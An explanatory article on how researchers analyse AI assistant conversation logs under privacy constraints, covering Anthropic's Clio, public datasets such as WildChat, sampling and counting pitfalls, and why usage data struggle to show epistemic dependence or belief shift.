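# Privacy-preserving analysis of AI usage data to detect effects on society

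## What usage data are and what researchers ask of them

In privacy-preserving analysis of AI usage data, software processes people's conversations with AI assistants, and researchers see only the overall patterns in how people use them. AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that reply in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Usage data are records of real conversations between people and an assistant, with details such as the time, language and account.

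Most published results describe what people use assistants for, such as programming or schoolwork. Some researchers also want to learn from the same records whether people have come to depend on assistants for their judgement, and whether people believe different things because of them. Those questions are much harder to answer, partly because logs don't record what people do or think after the conversation ends.

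### What a conversation log contains

According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI, for example, can collect users' prompts, any files, images, audio or video that come with them, and data from other services the user has connected. The browser or device also sends an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the date and time, the country and the type of device. The user's account includes a name, contact details, a date of birth and payment information.

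Anyone can inspect a simpler kind of record. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and published about a million of the resulting conversations. Each record has the text with its timestamps, the user's country and state, some browser details, and a scrambled code in place of the IP address. The average conversation has two and a half exchanges. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar identifiers, but warned that the codes and browser details might still let someone link several conversations to one person.

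An AI company has the text of a conversation because its computers need it to compose the reply. It also keeps the text for other purposes, which at OpenAI include research, product improvement, personalisation and detecting fraud and misuse. Retention periods vary. Anthropic, for example, keeps conversations for five years if the user lets it train models on them, and otherwise applies a 30-day period. A researcher who wanted to follow people's habits over several years would do best to study users who allowed training.

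In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he holds left-wing views on immigration. He also uses it for meal planning and job hunting. Johnson chose to share this with a reporter, but most people who type such things don't expect anyone else to read them. Deleting their names would do little to hide who they are, because a person's age, job, town and voting habits can together identify them.

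Outside researchers see almost none of this material. As Anthropic described it in 2026, they can either read the analyses that companies publish, which often address the company's questions rather than their own, or use public collections, which lean towards casual use. The public collections are also getting old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) relies on WildChat transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations out of date. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that its authors could not release. It repeats the analysis on a larger public edition of WildChat, but leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards because huge spikes in traffic suggested that much of it was not ordinary conversation.

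### Four obstacles inside the companies

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes four obstacles to studying usage data, even for the companies that hold them. People tell assistants private things about their lives and their employers, so reading the logs intrudes on their privacy. Reviewing the logs by hand would be repetitive and sometimes distressing. Publishing the results could show competitors who a company's users are. People also send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

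Anthropic's Clio tries to get around these obstacles by having a language model read the conversations, so that analysts see only descriptions of groups of similar ones. This makes the volume manageable and spares human reviewers from reading the conversations themselves. It also reduces the intrusion on users' privacy, though Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some private details could still appear in the descriptions.

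Companies also have a competitive reason to keep their users' habits private, which no software can remove. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) names competitive concerns as one reason companies withhold their logs. Anthropic published Claude's most common uses anyway, while acknowledging that this could hurt it commercially. Another company could reasonably withhold such findings, and the public would not know what they were.

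### Epistemic dependence and belief shift

Some harms, unlike epistemic dependence and belief shift, can be detected by reading a single reply. For example, if an assistant gives the wrong date for an election or a dangerous dose of a medicine, anyone who knows the right answer can spot the error.

Epistemic dependence is relying on an assistant's judgement so much that one becomes less able, or less likely, to form and check judgements oneself. For example, a tenant who used to read every lease before signing it now pastes the lease into an assistant, asks whether it is fair, and signs if the answer is yes. She has become dependent if, after two years, she can no longer spot a bad clause or no longer thinks to look for one. Frequent use alone does not show dependence, because a tenant who asks for a second opinion and then argues with it may be reading leases better than before.

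A belief shift is a change in what a person or population believes or values that would not have happened without the AI use. Suppose a man who has always opposed nuclear power discusses it with an assistant over several evenings and comes to support it. This is a belief shift if he would otherwise still be opposed, but not if the newspaper series he was reading that month would have changed his mind anyway. The change is not necessarily bad, since he may simply be better informed.

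Every reply in both stories could be accurate, polite and within the company's rules. In Johnson's ballot session, for example, ChatGPT told him that it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. But Rafael Batista, a fellow at Johns Hopkins University who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that pushes voters further the way they already lean, so that they leave more confident without necessarily having learned more about the world.

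Analyzing many conversations together can reveal some problems that are not visible in a single reply. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation. Dependence is harder to detect even this way, because the deciding evidence, such as whether the tenant can still read a lease, may never enter the log.

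Anthropic (2026) treats two problems as open in a research agenda for its Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on the world. One is how to detect a decline in critical thinking that comes from deferring to AI. The other is how to measure large-scale changes in belief that stem from many people consulting the same few models.

### Four kinds of claim

Researchers use usage data to support four kinds of claim: how often something appears in conversations, what it occurs together with, how AI use affects its users, and how it affects a society, including non-users. Each kind is harder to establish than the one before. Asking an assistant whom to vote for is a convenient example because two organisations measured something similar in the same autumn.

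Anthropic measured how often people discuss politics and elections with Claude, using a random sample of 250,000 US conversations from 21 to 27 September 2026, a little over five weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% dealt with politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% dealt specifically with elections and voting (Financial Express, *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results*, 2026). Users asked Claude for a voting recommendation in only 0.01% of the sample, or about 25 conversations.

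Counting people gives a much bigger number. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October. Eight per cent were using chatbots for information about the elections, and 40% of those wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote. That is 3.2% of all adults, or roughly 6% of chatbot users, since only about half of adults use chatbots.

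Both figures can be right. Suppose that a thousand people have a hundred conversations each over an autumn, and sixty of them ask once for help with their vote. Those sixty are 6% of the people, but their requests appear in only 0.06% of the conversations. Johnson's whole evening with his ballot might count as one conversation among many about meal plans. The rest of the gap could come from the later date of the survey, from differences between Claude's users and other people, or from the wording, since "suggestions" covers more than asking outright whom to pick. Even the easiest kind of claim therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the percentage is of people, conversations or something else.

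A count can also be relevant to dependence on AI without showing whether anyone's judgement got weaker. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab access to aggregate results. The researchers found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of Claude conversations. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

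Researchers can go a step further and claim that two things occur together. In the same programme, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford found that Claude refusing or disagreeing was correlated with people pushing back. A similar study of voting might find that people who receive an outright recommendation sound surer of their choice afterwards. The recommendation may have made them surer, or people who have nearly decided may ask more bluntly and so get blunter answers. Ascandal involving one candidate may also have made both the assistant's answer clear and the voter confident. The scandal would then be a confounder, something that influences both the AI use and the outcome, so that the two move together without one causing the other. Collecting ten times as many conversations would measure the pattern more precisely but would not rule out any of the three explanations.

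Whether the assistant *made* voters surer depends on how sure they would have been without it. The standard way to find out is a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit voters, randomly assign them to consult an assistant or look up the candidates some other way, and then compare how confident and how well informed the two groups are. Because the assignment is random, voters who have heard about the scandal should be split about equally between the groups. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial on emotional well-being that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks under different conditions.

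Epistemic dependence and belief shift both belong at this level or above it. "Weakens" and "would not have happened without" are claims about causes, so neither a count nor a correlation alone can establish them, however large the sample. Trials have limits too, since four weeks is short compared with the two years over which the tenant lost her ability to spot a bad clause.

Effects on a whole society are even harder to detect. By Pew Research Center's figures, about 92% of US adults were not using chatbots for election information, but chatbots could still affect them indirectly. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT told him that one of the Senate candidates had less detailed material on the subject publicly available. Campaigns that noticed this might start writing for chatbots, which could also change the leaflets that go to voters who never use one. A trial comparing individual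 voters would miss this change because both groups would get the same leaflets.

Effects on individuals also do not simply add up. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people who sought vote suggestions changed their vote as a result, or about 0.3% of adults. If they moved in both directions, the changes would largely cancel out, but if most of them had consulted the same model and it leaned slightly one way, they could decide a close race. Conversation logs would not show which had happened, since Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, covers only what people say to the assistant, not what they do afterwards.

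### From public datasets to company records

University researchers made the subject accessible to more people by publishing users' conversations with AI models. From April to August 2023, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley ran a free website where visitors could chat with 25 different models. That September, Zheng and colleagues released a million of the conversations as LMSYS-Chat-1M. The WildChat dataset followed in May 2024.

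Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), posted on 12 December, presents the Clio system and an analysis of a million Claude conversations. Anthropic had also used Clio in the months before the 2024 US election to look for political misuse.

On 21 March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced their studies of affective use, meaning use that involves emotional engagement. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users alongside the randomised trial. In June, *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a Google Research method for summarising chatbot use that mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the result.

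In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published large usage reports within a week of each other. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude's use and less than 8% of ChatGPT's. This difference is a good reason not to treat one company's users as representative of the public.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let the Stanford and Oxford labs and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude usage data. Each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May through Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights that August. The researchers could not read the conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data.

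## Whose conversations enter the sample

Published estimates of the share of AI use that is for work range from about a quarter to almost nine-tenths, probably because the researchers studied different products. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports 82% to 89% for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for companies that use software such as Word and Outlook, and compares this with 27% for ChatGPT. Both figures may be right for their products, but neither is a good estimate for AI use in general.

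Research on dependence has the same problem. A sample of office workers drafting emails would miss most of the people who ask an assistant whether to end their marriage. Finding little sign of dependence among the office workers would be no reason to think it is rare elsewhere.

### The largest studies

The 27% comes from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to sort a sample of messages into categories. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises its main results. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up about 77% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. People were asking for information or advice in 51.6% of cases, wanted the model to do something for them in 34.6%, and were expressing themselves in 13.8%.

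Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied Microsoft's consumer Copilot. Their software labeled each conversation with one of about 30 topics and, separately, with a purpose such as learning or getting advice. Technology was the most common topic overall, followed by work and career, then health and fitness. On phones, health and fitness came first at every hour of the day. The paper ranks the topics without giving percentages, so the share of phone conversations about health is unknown.

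*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Microsoft study, examined which parts of people's jobs AI can help with. It used a language model to match Bing Copilot conversations to 332 work activities from a US government database of occupations, once for what the user wanted and once for what the AI did. Users mostly wanted to learn or communicate something, while the AI mostly explained and taught. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

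The latest general report on Claude usage is the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series on how people use its products (Anthropic, 2026). It sorts chats by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

| Study | Product and users | Period | Sample |
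|---|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | ChatGPT, consumer use | May 2024 to July 2025 | 1.1 million messages |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Copilot, without business or education accounts | 7 January to 25 September 2025 | 37.5 million conversations |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Bing Copilot, US only | January to September 2024 | 100,000 random conversations, plus 100,000 that users had rated |
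| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code and direct API traffic | Spring 2026 | Some conversations from every day |

These results are hard to compare, even where the users are similar, because the companies classify conversations differently. If a student asks for an explanation of photosynthesis, OpenAI's scheme would probably count this as asking, Microsoft's as science and learning, and Anthropic's as an explanation.

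### Products and plans

The results in the Clio paper cover only Claude's Free and Pro plans, which individuals use. Tamkin and colleagues left out the Team and Enterprise plans, which organisations buy, and the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. They also left out certain customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. If a lawyer drafts contracts on her firm's Enterprise account and asks about her back pain on her own Pro account, only the conversation about back pain can enter the sample. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic to look for misuse, but kept those results internal.

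Later editions of the Economic Index include API traffic. Anthropic first reported on a large share of this traffic in September 2025, counting only requests sent directly to the company. Coding was the most common use of both the API and the Claude.ai website, but coding and office administration were more common on the API. The January and March 2026 reports also covered both. In the January report, Anthropic found that people worked with the model in just over half of Claude.ai conversations, for example to learn something or revise a draft, while most API requests handed over a task.

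The June edition added more detail on Cowork and Claude Code, two products that can carry out long tasks on their own. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that about two-thirds of the gap in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest from different tasks. A researcher studying whether people still do their own thinking when they write could therefore reach opposite conclusions from Cowork and Claude Code data.

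Even within one profession, the mix of tasks in a sample depends on the product it is drawn from. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

OpenAI has since studied the workplace accounts that consumer studies leave out. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked 17.4 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages to job titles at 1,764 organisations. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. The researchers measured use six months after each organisation signed up and included only organisations whose workspace was still active, so a company that cancelled after three months would not appear.

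### Dates, languages and exclusions

The Clio paper bases its general picture of Claude use on eight days in October 2024. Earlier editions of the Economic Index also used samples of about a week, but the June 2026 edition sampled every day, and its results show how much the choice of week can matter. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's September count of requests for voting recommendations might likewise have been higher in the last week before the election.

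Sampling over a longer period avoids this problem, but researchers must then decide how to weight the days. Costa-Gomes and colleagues drew about 144,000 conversations a day, whether the day was busy or quiet. If Copilot's use grew during 2025, conversations from January make up a larger share of their sample than of the year's actual use.

Researchers also restrict samples by language and country. Tomlinson and colleagues used only US conversations because their database describes American jobs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* covers only people who used Bing Copilot with an English-language interface. These choices are sensible for the papers' research questions, but both samples could miss a habit that is common in Japan or Brazil.

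Some exclusions remove behaviour that matters for studying dependence. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* started with WildChat's roughly one million transcripts and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped immediate refusals and anything that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. Explicit material is a sizeable part of WildChat. Zhao and colleagues report that at least one of two automated detectors flagged over 10% of users' messages as toxic, and most of the messages that one of the detectors flagged were sexual. Some of these may have been part of a long attachment to a chatbot character, so a study of emotional reliance would need to keep them.

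People can also exclude themselves from a sample. WildChat's visitors had to accept a data-sharing agreement and confirm their choice before they could type anything. Someone with an embarrassing medical question could read the agreement and leave, so the most private uses of AI are probably rarer in WildChat than in a company's own logs.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers can freely read WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and use them to try out a method before running it on private data. But the people in these datasets came to unusual websites for particular reasons. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat through two chatbots, one on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, which they hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Users didn't need an account. About 22% of their IP addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

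LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration of Vicuna, an open model, and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). The paper also notes that the dataset has little information beyond the text. English makes up 78% of exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 53% in WildChat. Each dataset has about a million conversations from a little over 200,000 internet addresses, or roughly five conversations per address. Addresses are a poor measure of how many people took part, because a family may share one and a commuter may use several in a day.

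Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both datasets to compare them with Claude's traffic. On Claude, building web and mobile applications was the largest category, at over 10% of conversations, and writing, research and education each made up 6% to 10%. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what the models could do or would refuse, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. That makes sense for a site where people compare models. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing the two datasets, also found the Midjourney prompts in WildChat, along with a group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

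Tamkin and colleagues put coding at 15% to 25% of conversations in all three sources. But Zhao and colleagues found only 6.7% in WildChat, using a different classifier on the opening messages of English conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports 14.5% for the least active users in a larger version of WildChat. Since estimates for a single dataset vary this much, small differences between datasets may come from how conversations were classified rather than from the users.

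*Adopt ≠ Adapt* finds that WildChat skews towards highly proficient "power" users, whereas Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the public datasets lean towards casual use. WildChat's mix of topics and purposes was closer to that of Bing Copilot's most active users than its least active ones, and even people who used WildChat on only a few days did a lot of programming and creative writing. The analysis excludes traffic spikes, which came largely from prompts built on the same template, for tasks such as translation.

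Both descriptions can be true. Someone generating image prompts on a free website looks casual compared with professionals who use Claude all day, but expert compared with someone who asks Bing for a shop's opening hours. WildChat is therefore a weak basis for estimating how common dependence is among ordinary users.

### People, conversations and messages

Counting conversations rather than people made requests for voting advice look rarer, but it can also make a habit look more common than it is. Suppose that in one month 90 people each have one chat about homework, and 10 people each have 30 chats with an assistant they treat as a companion. Companionship chats are then 300 of the 390 conversations, or 77%, but only 10% of people have them.

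Counting messages would widen the gap further. If each homework chat has 4 messages and each companionship chat has 40, companionship accounts for 12,000 of 12,360 messages, or 97%. The headline "most AI use is companionship" would then be true if use is measured in messages, but it would badly mislead readers about how many people use AI this way. A company planning how many computers it needs should probably count messages, while a health service estimating how many people might need help should count people.

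To study Claude use in general, Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random, so long and short ones were equally likely to be included. To compare languages, they picked Claude's replies at random and then removed duplicates from the same conversation, so a conversation with twenty replies was about twenty times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. Clio checks how many accounts contributed to a cluster before showing it to analysts, but the paper reports its main categories as shares of conversations.

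*Adopt ≠ Adapt* comes closer to counting people rather than conversations. It averaged each user's conversations within a day, then across that user's days, and then across users, so someone who chatted constantly on one day did not dominate the results. It also sampled similar numbers of light and heavy users, because most people use Copilot on only a few days and a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. The resulting 11,905 people had 812,650 conversations, about 68 each, which is far more than a typical user has. The sample is good for comparing light and heavy users, but its overall average is not a reliable estimate for the public.

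Tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, are an even less direct measure of how many people use it. Chatterji and colleagues found that the number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. More users, more questions per user and longer answers could all have contributed.

Researchers also can't safely infer who the users are from what they ask. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic explains that managers use Claude for other things. The survey is also skewed, since only 12% of the linked respondents were women and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions.

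### What one company's log misses

When a person stops using an assistant, the log ends without showing why. She may have lost interest, switched to a rival or decided that she was relying on it too much. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* acknowledges that its data could not show whether a user's last recorded conversation was in fact their last.

When occasional users leave, it can look as if people are growing more dependent on an assistant. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, of whom 20 consult it about every decision and 80 try it now and then. If 40 of the occasional users leave, the share of heavy users rises from 20% to 33%, though nobody's habits have changed. Departures might also explain the finding in Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index that long-standing users have more successful conversations. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) lists the three explanations considered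 in the Index: people learn with practice, early adopters were different to begin with, or those who got poor results gave up.

An influx of new users can also look like a change in existing users' habits. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks on Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed individual users and found that their habits barely changed, but that newcomers used Copilot differently. The drop therefore does not show that people were learning to use it for harder things. Costa-Gomes and colleagues saw Copilot conversations move from programming towards society, culture and history during 2025, and suggested that existing users had broadened their habits while less technical people joined. Their data cannot show how much each contributed, because they drew a fresh sample each day and did not follow users from month to month.

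People who have never used AI are missing from every log, so logs alone cannot show whether users check facts less carefully than non-users. Researchers can survey both groups and ask non-users why they don't use AI, although Chatterji and colleagues caution that people may misremember or misreport how much they use it.

One company's records also cover only its own product. Chatterji and colleagues could identify businesses without a ChatGPT Enterprise account, but could not tell whether those businesses used a competitor's assistant instead. The same gap could distort a study of epistemic dependence in individuals. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether a contract is fair, then pastes the same contract into Claude to check the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have a record of only one conversation, so in both logs she would appear to have accepted the first answer without checking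 it.

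## Summarising and clustering conversations with a language model

Anthropic's Clio condenses a sample of conversations in stages. A language model summarises each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters, and a second model writes a title and description for each cluster. Each stage removes some detail that a study of dependence on AI may need.

### From one conversation to a cluster

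Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with six conversations from WildChat. In one, a user asks which of several things was not an issue the colonists had with England. The question ends with "(1 Point)", so the user probably copied it from a graded quiz.

Clio begins by answering the same set of questions about every conversation, such as what the user wants or which language they are using. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Simple code can answer some of them, such as how many messages there are, and a language model answers the rest by reading the transcript. In 2024 this model was Claude 3 Haiku, which is small and cheap. Anthropic instructed it to answer in English in at most two sentences, to leave out names and other proper nouns, and to assume neither good nor bad faith.

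When the answer is a category or a number, Clio counts how often each one occurs. Open-ended answers need further processing. For the quiz question, Clio turns the transcript into one sentence that omits the "(1 Point)": the user wants answers to multiple-choice questions about historical events involving the colonies and England.

Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It uses a publicly available model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers per summary. These numbers work like coordinates on a map, and texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates even if they share few words. A summary about a quiz on the French Revolution should be close to the one about the colonies and far from a request for help with a broken dishwasher.

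Only the summary is embedded, so the wording of the facet determines which conversations count as similar. If the facet is about topics, a tenant who signs any lease the assistant approves will be clustered with a lawyer who argues with the assistant over every clause. To group dependent users, a researcher would have to ask the model about dependence directly, and its answers to such questions are much less reliable than its answers about topics.

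The next stage takes the coordinates and sorts them into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Its objective is to make this total as small as possible:

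$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{v \in C_j} \lVert v - c_j \rVert^2$$

Here *v* is the position of a summary, *C<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*th cluster and *c<sub>j</sub>* is its centre. K-means looks for the grouping with the lowest sum of squared distances from each summary to the centre of its cluster.

The algorithm does not always find that grouping. Suppose there were only two coordinates and four summaries, at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high. With two clusters, putting the left-hand corners together and the right-hand corners together gives a total of 4. Putting the top corners together and the bottom corners together gives 16, which is much worse. But if the centres start in the middle of the top and bottom edges, every corner is already closest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops there.

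Anthropic uses a larger *k*, sometimes many thousands, for larger samples. It does not publish the values, because spammers could use them to work out how much they can do before their activity forms its own cluster. Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version and chose *k* to give an average of about 150 conversations per cluster.

K-means assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, and it produces *k* clusters whether or not the data contain *k* natural groups. Tamkin and colleagues think conversations mostly don't form natural groups, and that one type gradually blends into the next. The boundaries between clusters are therefore somewhat arbitrary.

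The quiz question's cluster has no name yet. To name it, a more capable model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, both of which should fit the first set but not the second. The quiz question's cluster got the title "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics". This cluster could include both a pupil who has an assistant do a quiz and a teacher who is writing one, although only the pupil is handing over the thinking that the quiz is meant to test.

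Clio withholds clusters that are too small and removes those whose titles or descriptions reveal private details. Thousands of clusters can remain, so Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. The full list may be too long for Claude to process at once, so Clio embeds the titles and descriptions and uses k-means again to divide the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match the clusters assigned to them.

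The process repeats until there are few enough categories to browse. The size of each level is found by multiplying the number of entries in the level below by (*n*<sub>top</sub>/*n*<sub>base</sub>)<sup>1/(*L*−1)</sup>, where *n*<sub>top</sub> and *n*<sub>base</sub> are the numbers of entries at the top and bottom and *L* is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)<sup>1/2</sup> = 1/10, so the middle level has 100 categories.

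The quiz question is grouped under "Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects", which is in turn grouped under "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development". This top-level category includes both a pupil who may be cheating on a quiz and a professor drafting a paper.

Finally, analysts explore the results as a tree or a two-dimensional map. They can colour the map by another facet to see, for example, which clusters contain the most Spanish conversations or the most refusals. They can also check how a cluster has changed over time.

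Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Almost all of the money goes on reading the transcripts.

| Stage | Input | Output | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facet extraction | 100,000 transcripts | 100,000 short summaries | $45.00 |
| Embedding and k-means | The summaries | About 1,000 unnamed clusters | Not included |
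| Titles and descriptions | A sample of summaries for each cluster | About 1,000 titles and descriptions | $3.75 |
| Hierarchy | The titles and descriptions | About 100 mid-level and 10 top-level categories | $0.06 |

The estimate assumes short conversations and a single facet. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study of Claude usage, used 17 facets. That many would cost several times as much at the same prices, but still far less than paying people to read the transcripts.

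Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calliope* that using embeddings is a mistake. They point out that Clio has a model write a detailed summary, compresses it into a fixed list of numbers, and then needs another model to work out what the grouped summaries have in common. Their alternative, developed at Google, uses text throughout. A model extracts keywords from each conversation, proposes topics based on the most frequent keywords, and assigns each summary to one of those topics. This makes it easier to see why a conversation was assigned to its topic, but the model has to process each conversation several times. On a dataset of over a million short requests, this method cost about $175, compared with $40 for Google's earlier embedding-based system.

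### Tests of accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues first checked each stage by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations came from ordinary use, and Anthropic's safety software had picked out the other half. For the ordinary half, the figure was 93%, though with only 100 conversations the true rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%. The most common problem was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests.

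Smaller errors are easy to miss. In another of the six WildChat examples, a user wants a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing, but the summary describes the clip as being about digital marketing. This hardly affects a count of marketing requests, but a similar error could matter a great deal if the facet were whether someone had changed their mind.

The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters. They judged 97% of the cluster titles accurate and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Most of these mismatches were subtle. For example, a cluster about analysing business case studies might include a conversation in which someone wanted a stock analysed for another reason.

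To test the whole process at once, the researchers created conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics within each one and then write conversations about them, producing 19,476 synthetic transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the transcripts without access to the categories. The researchers then gave it the list, and it assigned each cluster to a category. This put 94% of the transcripts in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

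Accuracy varied little by language. It was highest in English (95.4%), followed by Ukrainian (95.2%) and Spanish (95.0%), and lowest in Georgian (92.7%). This is reassuring for comparing topics across countries, although Claude may summarise a Georgian conversation it wrote itself more easily than a slang-filled one written by a Georgian teenager.

On a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude's tendency to avoid such topics made both the transcripts and the summaries worse, and that some of the 18 categories overlapped. Conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, for instance, are hard to tell apart.

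The 94% is impressive, but the test was easier than Clio's normal job in two ways. Each transcript started from a single topic, whereas real conversations can change topic. Clio also had the correct list of broad categories, which it has to generate itself when it analyses real conversations. When the researchers had it generate the categories for the synthetic transcripts, most of the results were sensible, but a significant share of the questions about geopolitics ended up under a heading that combined explaining complex topics with troubleshooting technology.

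A bigger problem for research on dependence is that these tests were almost entirely about topics. The one exception was a 1-to-5 rating of how concerning each conversation was, and Claude's ratings of the 200 hand-checked conversations had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers. The paper did not test facets about the user's emotional state or the assistant's behaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) therefore warns researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures in support of clusters based on such facets. Detecting whether a user is deferring to the assistant requires judging behaviour and state of mind, so the 94% figure is very weak evidence of how well Clio would do it.

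### How clusters mislead

The same appendix contains Anthropic's guidance for the outside researchers who used Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) in 2026. Anthropic asked them to treat cluster titles and descriptions as Claude's interpretations of the conversations, and explained several ways those interpretations go wrong.

If a facet requires an answer about every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the conversation gives no basis for one. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. If someone asks for book recommendations, Claude might infer that they dislike running because they seem to prefer sitting still. Similarly, if a facet asks what the assistant did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation, however well it went. The resulting clusters make problems look more common and more serious than they are.

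A researcher studying dependence could easily assume the reliance they are trying to detect. Suppose they ask a language model about each conversation, "In what way does this user rely on the assistant's judgement?" The model might then describe someone who wanted to know the capital of Mongolia as relying on the assistant for geographical facts. After a quarter of a million such answers, the researcher would have many clusters describing kinds of reliance and no way of telling which are worrying.

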